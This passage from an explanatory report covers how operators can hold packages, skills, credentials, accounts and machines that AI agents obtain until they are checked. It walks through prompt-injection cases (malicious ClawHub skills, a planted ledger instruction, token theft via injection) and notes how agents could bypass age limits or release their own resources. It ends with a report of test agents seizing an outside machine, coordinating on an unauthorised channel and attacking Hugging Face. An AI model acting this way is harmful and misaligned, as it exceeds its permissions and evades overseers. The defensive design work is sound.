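Mike Fiedler, who works on the index's security, reported in *Project Quarantine* (2024) that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months. They restored only one and removed the others. Wrongful quarantines therefore seem rare, at least when administrators choose projects from reports. The figures don't show how many harmful projects nobody reported, or how many people had installed the 140 before the quarantine began. According to the index's review of 2025, administrators dealt with about two thirds of malware reports within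 four hours and 92 per cent within a day. Those times start from the report, so quick responses give little protection to an agent that installs a package minutes after its release.

### How cooldowns hold new releases

A cooldown covers that early period by making an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. The installer checks when each version was uploaded to the package index and picks the newest one that is old enough. Suppose the shop requires seven days, and version 4.1 of an image library came out last month and version 4.2 on Monday. An agent that installs the library on Wednesday gets version 4.1. If every version is too new, the installation fails.

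Package managers, the programs that download and install packages, quickly adopted settings that exclude recently published releases. For JavaScript, pnpm added a minimum age in September 2025, Yarn and Bun followed within weeks, and npm had one by early 2026. For Python, uv can exclude anything uploaded after a given date or within a given period, and pip added a cut-off date in early 2026. The units vary between tools. pnpm counts in minutes and npm in days, so a value of seven means a week in npm but only seven minutes in pnpm. Some private indexes don't publish upload times, and uv treats their packages as unavailable when a cut-off is set.

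A cooldown holds a release for a set time without a capability check, then makes it available even if nobody has examined it for the operator. This helps only if other people find the problem before the hold ends, so a cooldown works best against attacks that people notice quickly. Malicious code that stays dormant for a month can outlast it. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so several package managers let users exempt particular packages.

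An agent can usually change the age limit, because it is set in a file or a command-line option. If a build fails because a version is too new, an agent trying to fix it may well remove the limit. The operator can avoid this by enforcing the age limit on a private copy of the index and blocking the agent's access to the public one. The limit then also covers MCP servers that the agent installs as packages.

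### ClawHavoc and the screening of skills

Agent skills were easier to attack because their registries were newer and at first did little checking. In February 2026 the firm Koi Security published *ClawHavoc*, an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public registry where users of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw share skills. The audit classed 341 skills (about 12 per cent) as malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These are one firm's classifications, and they don't show how many users were harmed.

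The malicious skills were disguised as useful ones, such as tools for tracking cryptocurrency or summarising videos. Their documentation looked professional but included an instruction to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it meant downloading a password-protected archive, which is hard for antivirus software to scan.

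The skill contained only an instruction to fetch the malware from elsewhere, so a scanner that searched the skill's files for known malware might have found nothing. To catch this, a check has to follow the skill's instructions and examine whatever they fetch. The same instruction could work on a person or on an agent with permission to run commands.

OpenClaw responded within days by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, scan the skills on ClawHub. The service compares a hash of each skill with its records, and a language model analyses what the skill does. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the result is benign, attaches a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It also rescans existing skills daily. Publishers now need a GitHub account at least a week old, and ClawHub hides a skill after more than three users report it. Vercel's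 skill directory, skills.sh, also began showing the results of audits by outside security firms.

Only a malicious rating blocks a skill, since users can still install a suspicious one despite the warning. OpenClaw cautioned that scanning would not catch everything and might miss a carefully written hostile instruction. Daily rescanning helps when VirusTotal becomes able to detect a threat it missed at first. It helps much less if a skill has the agent read further instructions from a web page, because the page's owner can change them at any time without altering the skill.

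## How credentials and accounts are held before use

Anyone who has a copy of a key can use it, so quarantining one means either having the service that accepts it refuse it or hiding it from the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has restricted exposed keys itself since 2020. Newer systems built for agents mostly hide the key from the agent.

### Amazon's quarantine for exposed keys

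Programs sign in to AWS with access keys, each made up of an identifier and a secret. Programmers sometimes publish a key by accident, often in code they upload to a public site such as GitHub. When AWS detects this, it automatically attaches a quarantine policy to the key's user, which is an identity within the customer's account and may represent a program rather than a person. AWS then emails the customer, posts a notice on a dashboard and opens a support case. The customer has to delete the key.

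The policy denies a list of actions, such as starting machines and creating new keys, and these denials override the user's permissions. Anyone holding a quarantined key can still sign in and do whatever the user's permissions allow and the policy doesn't deny. This is closer to a partial release than to a quarantine, because an inert key couldn't authenticate at all. AWS doesn't disable the key because the customer's working systems may depend on it. AWS says the current version of the policy is meant to limit unauthorised charges without affecting existing resources.

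The list has more than tripled in length, from 28 entries in the original policy, which AWS created in August 2020, to 99 in the third version, last edited in March 2026. Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* reproduces a copy of the second version with 60 entries, and AWS had expanded that version to 89 by October 2024. The 60-entry copy doesn't stop a key from reading files in Amazon's main storage service, but the current policy does.

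Many of these additions to AWS's quarantine policy followed attacks. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counts about 29 new entries in October 2024 and matches several to abuses that security firms had already reported. Five cover Amazon's service for running AI models, which thieves had used at the key owners' expense. Others cover lesser-known services that attackers had used to mine cryptocurrency in an operation Clark's firm detected about a year earlier, in September 2023. A deny-list tends to lag like this because somebody has to recognise an action as harmful before adding it, a weakness shared by Lampson's controls on covert channels.

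In March 2023 Hercz, a cloud consultant, published a key on GitHub to time AWS's response. The key belonged to a test user whose only permission was to list the contents of one storage area.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key |
| 12:34:19 | AWS attaches the quarantine policy, 67 seconds later |
| 12:34:32 | Somebody begins making calls with the key |
| 12:35:08 | Hercz receives AWS's email |

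The stranger's calls all failed. Hercz thought they had reached AWS before the new policy took full effect, since changes to permissions take a moment to spread through its systems. But according to the log entry he reproduces, AWS refused the call because the test user never had permission to make it. The call wasn't on the deny-list either. The test therefore shows how fast AWS attaches the policy, but not how soon the policy starts to work or how much harm it prevents.

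### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Clutch Security, a security firm, deliberately leaked AWS keys on code-hosting sites, package indexes and forums, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). The firm Cybenari ran a similar test with decoy keys, which ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* and the newsletter tl;dr sec summarise. The time before somebody used a key was:

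| Where the key appeared | Clutch's test | Cybenari's test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A few minutes | 127 seconds |
| Python Package Index | Several hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | Several hours | About an hour |
| npm's package index | Nobody used the key | 60 seconds |

The disagreement over npm suggests that the exact times depend heavily on how the testers published the keys. Some early users of the keys are not thieves. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. A guest on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2024) had a similar experience with a firm that scans for leaked secrets.

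Some of the strangers in Clutch's test behaved like attackers, exploring the test accounts, gaining further rights, moving between systems and trying to run expensive computing jobs. AWS quarantines exposed keys automatically, but Clutch concluded that this didn't prevent all misuse. It released a program that disables a key completely as soon as AWS flags it.

### Keys that stay in quarantine for years

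Since AWS leaves the final decision to the customer, a quarantine can last indefinitely. In August 2026 the security firm Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked keys that had all worked when it first found them. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reported that 88 per cent still worked. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, 929 carried a quarantine policy. Truffle could list the policies of only 1,157 users, so the true number may well be higher.

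Of the quarantined users, 112 had the original version of the policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023. AWS had therefore told the owners at least three years earlier, but the keys still worked. Similarly, GitGuardian (2026) found that 64 per cent of secrets of all kinds that were valid in 2022 were still valid in 2026.

Most of these keys probably matter little. In Truffle's study, the median account with readable spending spent three cents in July 2026, and Truffle thinks owners neglect such keys because the accounts are abandoned experiments. However, 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. Of these, 526 were root keys, which belong to the account itself rather than to a user. Nobody can reduce a root key's permissions, so a policy that restricts users presumably can't contain them.

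An operator holding a new credential for an agent can be much stricter than AWS. AWS has to allow for systems that already depend on the key, but usually nothing depends on a key just issued for the agent's task. The gate can therefore start by refusing every action, then permit particular ones. If the operator forgets to permit an action the agent needs, the request fails and somebody notices, whereas a gap in a deny-list may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

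### What a credential broker does

A credential broker is a service that keeps the credential and makes authorised calls for the agent, which never sees the secret. It puts the revocable forwarder into practice, and it can attenuate access in the same way. Suppose the shop's email provider delivers its key directly to a broker. An order confirmation would then go out as follows:

1. The agent asks the broker to send the confirmation to a particular customer. It names the email account but supplies no key.
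2. The broker establishes which agent is asking and what task it is working on.
3. The broker checks that the task includes sending email and that this message, with this recipient, is within its scope.
4. The broker takes the key from its vault and makes the call to the email provider.
5. The broker returns the result to the agent, without the key or any other secret.

The operator quarantines the key by leaving it in the vault with no rule that permits its use, so every request fails at step 3. To release it, in full or in part, the operator adds a rule.

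*Scaling Managed Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a working version in the company's service for running agents on customers' behalf. In an earlier design, code written by its model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read (a prompt injection) only had to get Claude to look at its own environment to steal the access tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but this assumes that Claude can't do much with a limited token, which becomes a less safe assumption as the model improves.

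Anthropic now stores the tokens for outside services in a vault. Claude calls a tool through a proxy, which uses a session token to look up the right credential and then calls the service. For code repositories, the setup process instead uses the access token to copy the repository and configure its connection, so Claude can download and upload code without handling the token. Docker, the container company, gives the agent's sandbox a placeholder instead of a key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to an approved service.

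Hiding the key doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account. If hostile text leads the shop's agent to email out the customer list, the agent can still send the request through the broker. The check on task and scope is therefore as important as the vault. Anthropic explains how its proxy finds the credential, but not how the proxy would check whether a call suits the task.

A broker is also an attractive target because it holds many secrets in one place. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, gives the example of LiteLLM, which many companies use to route requests to AI models and which stores their keys. Attackers compromised it in March 2026 and took credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman proposes splitting the broker in two. One part approves or denies requests but can't read credentials, and the other issues credentials only with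 a signed approval from the first. An attacker would have to compromise both to issue credentials at will.

### Credentials that expire with the task

In Hartman's design, the agent receives a narrow, short-lived credential. An agent that needs to read a server's performance figures gets a token that allows only that and expires after 60 seconds. If it then needs to query a database, it must make a new request. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, sends moderate-risk ones to a person for approval, and for the riskiest requires a person to confirm their identity while the agent waits.

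A short enough expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. When Clutch replaced its keys every hour and leaked the new ones, strangers misused them just as often, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*. A token that lasts 60 seconds would have expired before anyone tried Cybenari's key on GitHub. Expiry is less useful if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens. In that case, Hartman relies on the broker detecting unusual requests and on decoy credentials that reveal a compromised agent when it uses one.

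*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, ties credentials more closely to the task. Somebody first writes a template for the task, such as "read these three tables and post to this channel". When the task starts, the system grants only permissions that appear in the template and that both the person responsible and the agent service already have. Rules set by the data's owners can reduce these further.

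A broker then issues a credential that expires no later than the end of the task. Using the credential also requires a second key, which stays in the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) and is never given to the model. Someone who steals only the credential can't use it. For each action, the harness fixes the complete request, including details such as the recipient, and has it checked against the ceiling. It then carries out exactly the request that was checked.

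The limit on an agent's permissions can't be raised during a task. If the agent obtains an account partway through, the template doesn't cover it, so the account is in effect quarantined until somebody authorises a new task that includes it. This works only if all the agent's actions go through the harness or a controlled network connection.

The ceiling on an agent's permissions can fall, which addresses the danger of combining permissions that are harmless separately. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two of its employer's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the payment company's support desk. When the agent requests the report, the harness withholds it until every control point has confirmed that the agent can no longer contact the support desk. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full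 account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, and the harness blocks the attempt. The summary can't carry the history either, because it has a fixed format with no free text.

Silverlock proposes this architecture but gives no test results. He acknowledges that it can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through an output format that allows too much. He also leaves open how an agent should serve several people with different permissions.

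### When the agent finds somebody else's key

A broker can't hide the contractor's key from an agent that has already read it, and the shop has no obvious right to find out what the key gives access to. Signing in would be the direct way to find out, but that already uses the key, even if the call changes nothing.

Testing a credential may reveal little about it. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) describes programs that check leaked credentials by making minimal live requests. These programs can confirm that a credential works, but they typically can't identify its owner or everything it permits. In Truffle's study, only about 15 per cent of the users whose policies Truffle tried to list allowed it to do so.

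The owner also can't tell a careful test from an attack. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* describes decoy keys that people leave where an intruder might look, and any use of one alerts its owner. Grafana Labs, a software company, had planted such decoys among its secrets. An attacker stole the secrets and ran a program that tested whether each one worked, including the decoys. An agent that tries the contractor's key out of curiosity would look much the same to whoever is watching.

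Testing a found key by using it may also be unlawful. Statutes such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and finding a key doesn't give anyone permission to use it. Whether a single read-only call would break the law may depend on the country, what the call obtains and what the operator knew or intended, so an operator shouldn't leave that judgement to an agent.

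Security researchers sometimes test keys they find. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on a leak of passwords and administrative keys from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Philippe Caturegli, the founder of a security consultancy, said he had tested the cloud keys, partly to see whether they still worked. Truffle tested thousands of strangers' keys with read-only calls and said it was notifying every owner it could identify. These people chose to run the tests and could explain them afterwards. The tests were not necessarily lawful, though, and they are a poor precedent for an agent building a website.

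The quarantine of a found key should therefore end in a report to the owner, not a test. For the shop, this would mean:

1. The gate blocks any call that contains the key, and the operator closes the agent's routes to the service that accepts it.
2. The operator records where the key was and what kind of key it appears to be, without copying the secret into further notes.
3. The operator tells the contractor, who can ask the other client to disable the key.
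4. If nobody can identify the owner, the operator reports the key to the company that issued it.

A report of an exposed key doesn't need to contain the secret. When AWS wrote to Hercz, it gave the key's identifier and the address of the page where the key had appeared. AWS accepts reports of exposed keys by email, and an issuer can test its own keys. The CyberWire's guest said GitHub passes suspected AWS keys to Amazon, which tests them. If the owner doesn't respond, the shop should still reject the key, because the owner hasn't given permission to use it.

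A key that belongs to the shop is much simpler to handle. An administrator can look up its permissions in the shop's account records without making a trial call. Because the agent has already read the key, the shop can then replace it and put the new one in the broker.

### Limits on accounts that agents open

In 2026, companies began selling ways for agents to open accounts. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that an agent could use Stripe Projects, a service from the payment company Stripe, to create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and obtain a token for publishing a website. A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can complete the other steps without one. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, and the agent never gets the card number.

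The main control is a spending cap. According to Cloudflare, Stripe by default lets an agent spend up to $100 a month with any one provider. Kernel, another provider that agents can sign up with through Stripe, says the default is often $50, so operators should check the limit on their own accounts. Stripe requires a payment method before an agent can take any paid plan. Customers can set an overall cap and provider-specific caps, which take precedence.

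If an upgrade costs more than the spending cap, the database provider Prisma rejects it before changing anything. Prisma also counts charges for extra usage towards the cap, so extra usage can't push a cheap plan over the cap.

A spending cap prevents large bills but doesn't quarantine the account, because the agent can publish a website or store customer data for far less than $100, and some plans are free. An agent with accounts at five providers could also spend $500 a month at Cloudflare's figure of $100 per provider, unless the customer sets a lower overall limit. Stripe encrypts the credentials for new accounts in a vault, but for local development it also writes them to an ordinary settings file by default. An agent that can read that file has the credentials as soon as the account exists.

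Holds work better on email accounts, because the provider can restrict what the agent sends until a person confirms the account. AgentMail, which provides inboxes for agents, lets an agent sign up by itself and name the person it works for. Until that person confirms the account, AgentMail rejects messages to anyone else. The launch post, *Show HN*, also gives a limit of ten messages a day. To confirm the account, the agent needs a six-digit code that AgentMail emails to the person.

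AgentMail then releases the account in stages. AgentMail's *Verify* gives a limit of 100 messages a day on the free plan. Those messages can go to no more than three different recipients in the first hour, five in the first day and ten in the first week. These recipient limits give the owner time to notice misuse before the agent has written to many strangers. Ten recipients a week could be too few for the shop's order confirmations.

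The confirmation code proves only that somebody could read the owner's email. If the shop's agent has access to the owner's inbox, it can collect the code and release the account. The owner might also pass on the code without asking what the account is for. The hold covers only sending, so the account can still receive mail. Nylas, which also provides email accounts for agents, publishes instructions for using incoming mail to sign up for other services, and warns users to respect those services' terms.

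The default limits on these services are:

| Service | Default limit | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects, according to Cloudflare | $100 a month with each provider | The customer sets another cap |
| Stripe Projects, according to Kernel | Often $50 a month | The customer sets another cap |
| AgentMail, before confirmation | Messages to the agent's own person only, ten a day | The six-digit code |
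| AgentMail, free plan after confirmation | 100 messages a day, with few recipients at first | The recipient limit rises over the first week |
| Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits*, free plan | 200 messages a day from each account and 3,000 a month | A paid plan |

Nylas's signup instructions give a lower default of 100 messages a day. Its paid plan has no daily limit per account, though operators can set one.

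Large cloud customers can use stricter controls for accounts in their own organisation. AWS lets them group accounts into organisational units and attach service control policies, which limit what anyone in those accounts can do, regardless of their permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Threat Actor Publishing Fake GitHub PoCs, Effective Remote Work Habits* mentions these policies as a way to enforce security rules that should never change. An operator could start every new account in a unit that permits only inspection, then release it by moving it to a less restricted unit. The agent must not be able to move accounts or edit the policies. The operator also has to protect the management account, which controls all the others. Truffle found 130 working root keys for management accounts among the leaked keys it tested.

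## How computers are held until they are checked

A quarantined machine usually has to run while somebody inspects it, so the operator must cut it off from anything it could affect.

Offices were quarantining laptops until they had been checked by the 2000s, a practice known as network admission control. When somebody plugs in an unknown laptop, the network equipment puts it on a restricted network, where it can reach little more than a server that checks its health and another that supplies updates. The check might cover whether the firewall is on and the antivirus software is current. A laptop that passes moves to the main network, and one that fails stays on the restricted network until somebody fixes it. Microsoft included a version of this in Windows Server 2008 and dropped it from the 2016 edition. In Microsoft's version, the health report came from software on the laptop, so an attacker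 who controlled the laptop could send a false one.

Attestation makes a false report much harder to produce, because a separate chip records what the machine has loaded and signs that record.

### How a machine reports what it has loaded

A computer starts in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM stores the result in a register that software can't set directly. Software can only extend the register, which changes its value as follows:

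*new value* = H(*old value* ‖ *hash of the next program*)

H is a hash function and ‖ means joining data end to end. The register returns to a fixed starting value when the machine restarts, so its final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious boot loader can add entries, but it can't remove the entry the earlier program made about it. Nobody knows a practical way to choose later entries that would give the register the expected value.

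To report on the machine, the TPM signs the register values with a key that stays in the chip. The signed report also includes a nonce, a random number that the checker has just chosen. Without the nonce, an attacker could save a report from before a break-in and send it afterwards.

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. For example, when a laptop joins an office network, the laptop is the attester and the network switch is the relying party. The verifier also depends on the manufacturer to vouch that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

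The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the machine collects the result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which has the verifier check it. For an agent's machine, the relying party would be the gate. The background-check model seems safer here, because a gate using the passport model also has to check that each result is recent.

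Attestation reports what software a machine has loaded but doesn't restrict the machine. Even an accurate report of malicious software only matters if the operator withholds something until the report is checked, usually network access, the secrets the machine needs, or both.

### Bolted's airlock

Bolted withholds both. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, designed it for clouds that rent out whole physical servers. On such a server, the previous customer may have altered the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Bolted puts each server in one of four states:

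| State | What the server can reach |
|---|---|
| Free | No customer's network |
| Airlock | Only the services that install software on it and check it |
| Allocated | The customer's own network |
| Rejected | Nothing else in the cloud |

A server goes through the airlock as follows:

1. The customer's script reserves a free server, creates an airlock network and moves the server onto it.
2. The server loads LinuxBoot, a small open-source replacement for most of its firmware, and a program that reports measurements.
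3. The attestation service compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.
4. If they match, the script moves the server to the customer's network and installs the operating system. If they don't, the server goes to the rejected pool.

The design keeps servers in the airlock apart from one another, since a compromised server could otherwise infect the others. The provider has to run the part that controls the network switches, which is only about 3,000 lines of code, but the customer can run everything else. A customer therefore doesn't have to rely on the provider's claim that the firmware is clean. But if the customer's AI agent could edit the script or the list of approved measurements, it could release its own servers.

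Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues compared the time to prepare one server with that of Foreman, a widely used installation tool that makes no such checks:

| Arrangement | Time to a working server |
|---|---|
| Bolted with LinuxBoot, no attestation | Under 3 minutes |
| Bolted with LinuxBoot and attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| Bolted with ordinary firmware, attestation, and an encrypted disk and network | About 7 minutes |
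| Foreman | About 11 minutes, going by the reported ratio |

Attestation added about 25 per cent to the preparation time. Bolted was still faster than Foreman because LinuxBoot finished its start-up tests in 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for the ordinary firmware, and because the servers fetched over the network only the parts of the disk image they needed.

The prototype could use only one airlock at a time, so servers had to queue for the check. Preparation times stayed fairly steady for up to eight simultaneous servers but rose sharply at sixteen. An agent that starts many machines at once would face the same delays unless the operator provided more airlocks. The servers tested in groups had no TPM chip, so those tests used a software imitation with delays copied from a real one.

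In 2019 Bolted was about to go into production, mainly for organisations that share a data centre and lend each other servers. It couldn't check the firmware of GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, because no standard method existed.

### Keylime and the second half of the key

Bolted uses an open-source system called Keylime for attestation. Keylime can also deliver secrets to a machine, and it withholds the means of reading them until the machine passes. Keylime's *Secure Payloads* describes the procedure, which for the shop's database password would go like this:

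1. The operator encrypts the password and splits the decryption key into two shares.
2. The operator sends the encrypted password and the first share to Keylime's program on the machine. (Keylime calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)
3. The verifier requests a signed report and compares it with the operator's policy.
4. If the machine passes, the verifier sends the second share.
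5. The program combines the shares and decrypts the password into memory, so that no readable copy remains on disk after a restart.

A simple way to split a key *K* is to pick a random number *V* of the same length and calculate *U* = *K* ⊕ *V*, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. *U* ⊕ *V* gives back *K*, but neither share alone reveals anything about *K*. A machine stuck in the airlock can therefore hold the encrypted password indefinitely without being able to use it.

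The verifier keeps checking the machine after releasing the key. If the machine later runs a program that isn't on the approved list, Keylime sends a signed notice to the customer's other machines, which can then reject the failed machine's certificate or block its connections. Keylime warns against relying on the failed machine to delete its own keys, because whoever has compromised it may ignore the notice. In a test on Bolted, the verifier detected an unapproved script in under a second, and the other servers had cut off the machine after about three seconds, which is still long enough for an agent to send a good deal of data.

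Keylime is still in active use. Fedora includes it in its 2026 packages, and SUSE documents its secure payloads for a current version of its Linux system. But checking software can itself have flaws, and two were disclosed in Keylime in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026) describes how Keylime's registrar, which stores the machines' public keys, accepted administrative requests without authenticating the sender. Version 7.14.1 fixed this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* covers a bug in the verifier, which used the same nonce every time instead of a random one. An attacker with full control of a machine could stockpile valid reports and send them after tampering with it. The bug affected only setups in which the machines initiate the reports, and the fix deletes one line of code.

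### The ready state of NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA has since added attestation to its GPUs as part of confidential computing, which uses encryption and hardware barriers to keep a machine's owner from reading the data a customer processes on it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the system on NVIDIA's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique key. A checking program on the customer's virtual machine first confirms that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them. It then gets a signed report from the GPU with 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and compares these with values NVIDIA publishes.

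A GPU that passes the check still doesn't accept work until the user or the software that manages the machines puts it into the "ready" state, according to NVIDIA. As in a quarantine, the check and the release are separate steps. Google Cloud tells customers to set the ready state again after every restart, so a restarted GPU is held again by default.

However, the ready state is set by running a single command on the machine itself with administrator rights. An agent with those rights could presumably run the command without waiting for the check. The ready state is therefore a useful safeguard against carelessness, but it is outside the agent's control only if the operator withholds those rights from the agent.

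The operator has a stronger hold on a computer when it keeps a secret on another machine and releases it only if the computer's report passes the check. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this method for a company that wants to run its AI model on somebody else's computers without revealing the model. The company encrypts the model and keeps the key. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the rented machine returns evidence about its processor, GPU and software. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state. If everything matches the company's policy, a key broker service confirms who is asking and releases the key over a secure channel. An operator could likewise encrypt customer records and withhold the key from an agent's machine until the machine has been checked.

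Outsiders can only partly examine how well NVIDIA's protection works, because most of it is proprietary. Gu and colleagues found that the commands passing between processor and GPU were encrypted, but some information about them was sent unencrypted.

*Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in this mode for production use, and that no cloud yet offered it on the newer B100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown from the mode of about 1 to 3 per cent when running well-configured models on B200 GPUs and 10 to 13 per cent when training them. Both work for the company Confidential.ai. They didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes.

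### One GPU machine from request to release

Suppose the shop's agent needs a machine with one GPU to run a model that removes the backgrounds from product photographs. An operator who combined these methods could handle the request as follows:

| Step | What happens | What is still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The gate checks the size and cost against the task and orders the machine | The agent has no cloud credential, so it can't order a bigger machine or a second one |
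| Start | The provider starts the machine from the operator's disk image, on an airlock network and without a role | The internet, the shop's network, other cloud services and the agent's login |
| Boot | The machine measures its software as it loads | All of the above, plus the GPU, which isn't ready, and the photographs, which are encrypted |
| Report | The verifier sends a nonce and checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU | The same as during boot |
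| Capability check | The gate reads the machine's role, network routes and permitted logins from the provider's records | The same as during boot |
| Release | The key broker releases the key to the photographs, the operator's start-up program sets the GPU to ready, and the gate opens the approved routes and gives the agent an ordinary login | Administrator rights, cloud roles and all other destinations |
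| Use | The verifier repeats its checks | The same as after release; a failed check also closes the network and cancels the keys |

If the machine fails before release, the gate has the provider delete it and confirms the deletion, since the provider keeps charging for a forgotten machine.

The capability check has to be separate from the attestation report, because attestation doesn't cover the machine's role. A machine with an administrator's role over the shop's whole cloud account would pass attestation as easily as one with no role, and only the provider's records show which role a machine has, if any.

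The individual parts come from ordinary computer security, where they were designed to guard against careless or malicious people. They should carry over well to agents, because blocking a network route or withholding a key works the same way whoever asked for the machine. The main difference is that an agent often needs administrator rights to install software. The operator can reduce this need by including the usual packages in the disk image.

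### What a passed check leaves open

Attestation identifies the software a machine has loaded, but not how someone will later use it. The shop's machine could pass every check and then, on the agent's instructions, use ordinary approved software to send thousands of unwanted messages or attack another company's website. The approved network routes limit such misuse more than attestation does.

Repeated checks help less with agents than with conventional servers. A server that runs the same few programs for months has a short, stable list of approved files, whereas an agent writes new scripts all the time. If the list has to include every script, almost any job will trigger an alarm. If it covers only installed programs, the agent can run any code through an approved one, such as the Python interpreter, without changing the measurements.

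An attacker with physical access to a server can also undermine the evidence. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that tamper with a server's memory connections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the latest, TEE.Fail, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including in some cases the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the researchers showed that this also defeats NVIDIA's GPU protection.

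These attacks require physical access to the machine, so how much they matter depends on who owns it. Bolted's design leaves physical security to the provider, which is reasonable when the provider is a large company with guarded data centres, but much less so when it is a stranger renting out a spare GPU at home. An operator should therefore restrict which providers an agent may use, as well as specify which measurements a machine must report.

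### Quotas and identity checks at outside providers

Large cloud providers hold back powerful machines by setting a quota for the number of GPUs (or of processors in GPU machines) that an account may run at once. New accounts often start with a quota of zero for the most powerful types. A customer who wants a higher quota has to request it, and the provider may refuse. Google Cloud doesn't let customers on a free trial add GPUs.

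Cloud providers set quotas to share out scarce hardware and to avoid unpaid bills and cryptocurrency mining, but an operator can use them too. If the shop leaves its GPU quota at zero, an agent that gets hold of a cloud credential can't start a GPU machine with it. The shop can request a quota of one when a task needs it. But quotas are a crude control, because they count hardware without considering its role or network access, and they often leave plenty of ordinary machines available. The agent also mustn't have permission to request increases, since providers grant some of them automatically.

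Identity checks are usually light. Amazon asks a new cloud customer for an email address, a phone number that can receive a code, and a payment card. An agent with access to its operator's messages and card might pass these checks, as it might with AgentMail's confirmation code. Some smaller hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later. Such a rule would help investigators find out who rented a machine, but it wouldn't put the machine on hold.

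If the shop's agent rents a machine from an outside provider in its own name, the shop can't move the machine to an airlock, read the provider's records or shut the machine down unless the provider cooperates. The provider may not accept that the shop has a right to ask, since the account is in whatever name the agent gave. Spending caps limit the size of the machine but not what it does. The shop's best protection is to block the agent's connections to providers it hasn't approved, so that every order has to go through the gate.

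The shop can also protect its own systems from a machine it doesn't control. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank whose systems refuse to deal with any computer that can't show it is in a good state. If the shop's database did the same, the agent's outside machine couldn't connect to it without passing attestation. The machine could still reach the rest of the internet, and it would still hold any of the shop's data that the agent had already copied to it.

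## What agents have done with resources they obtained

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over a machine that OpenAI didn't control. They used it with leaked passwords to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack, which an agent proves by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an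 unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

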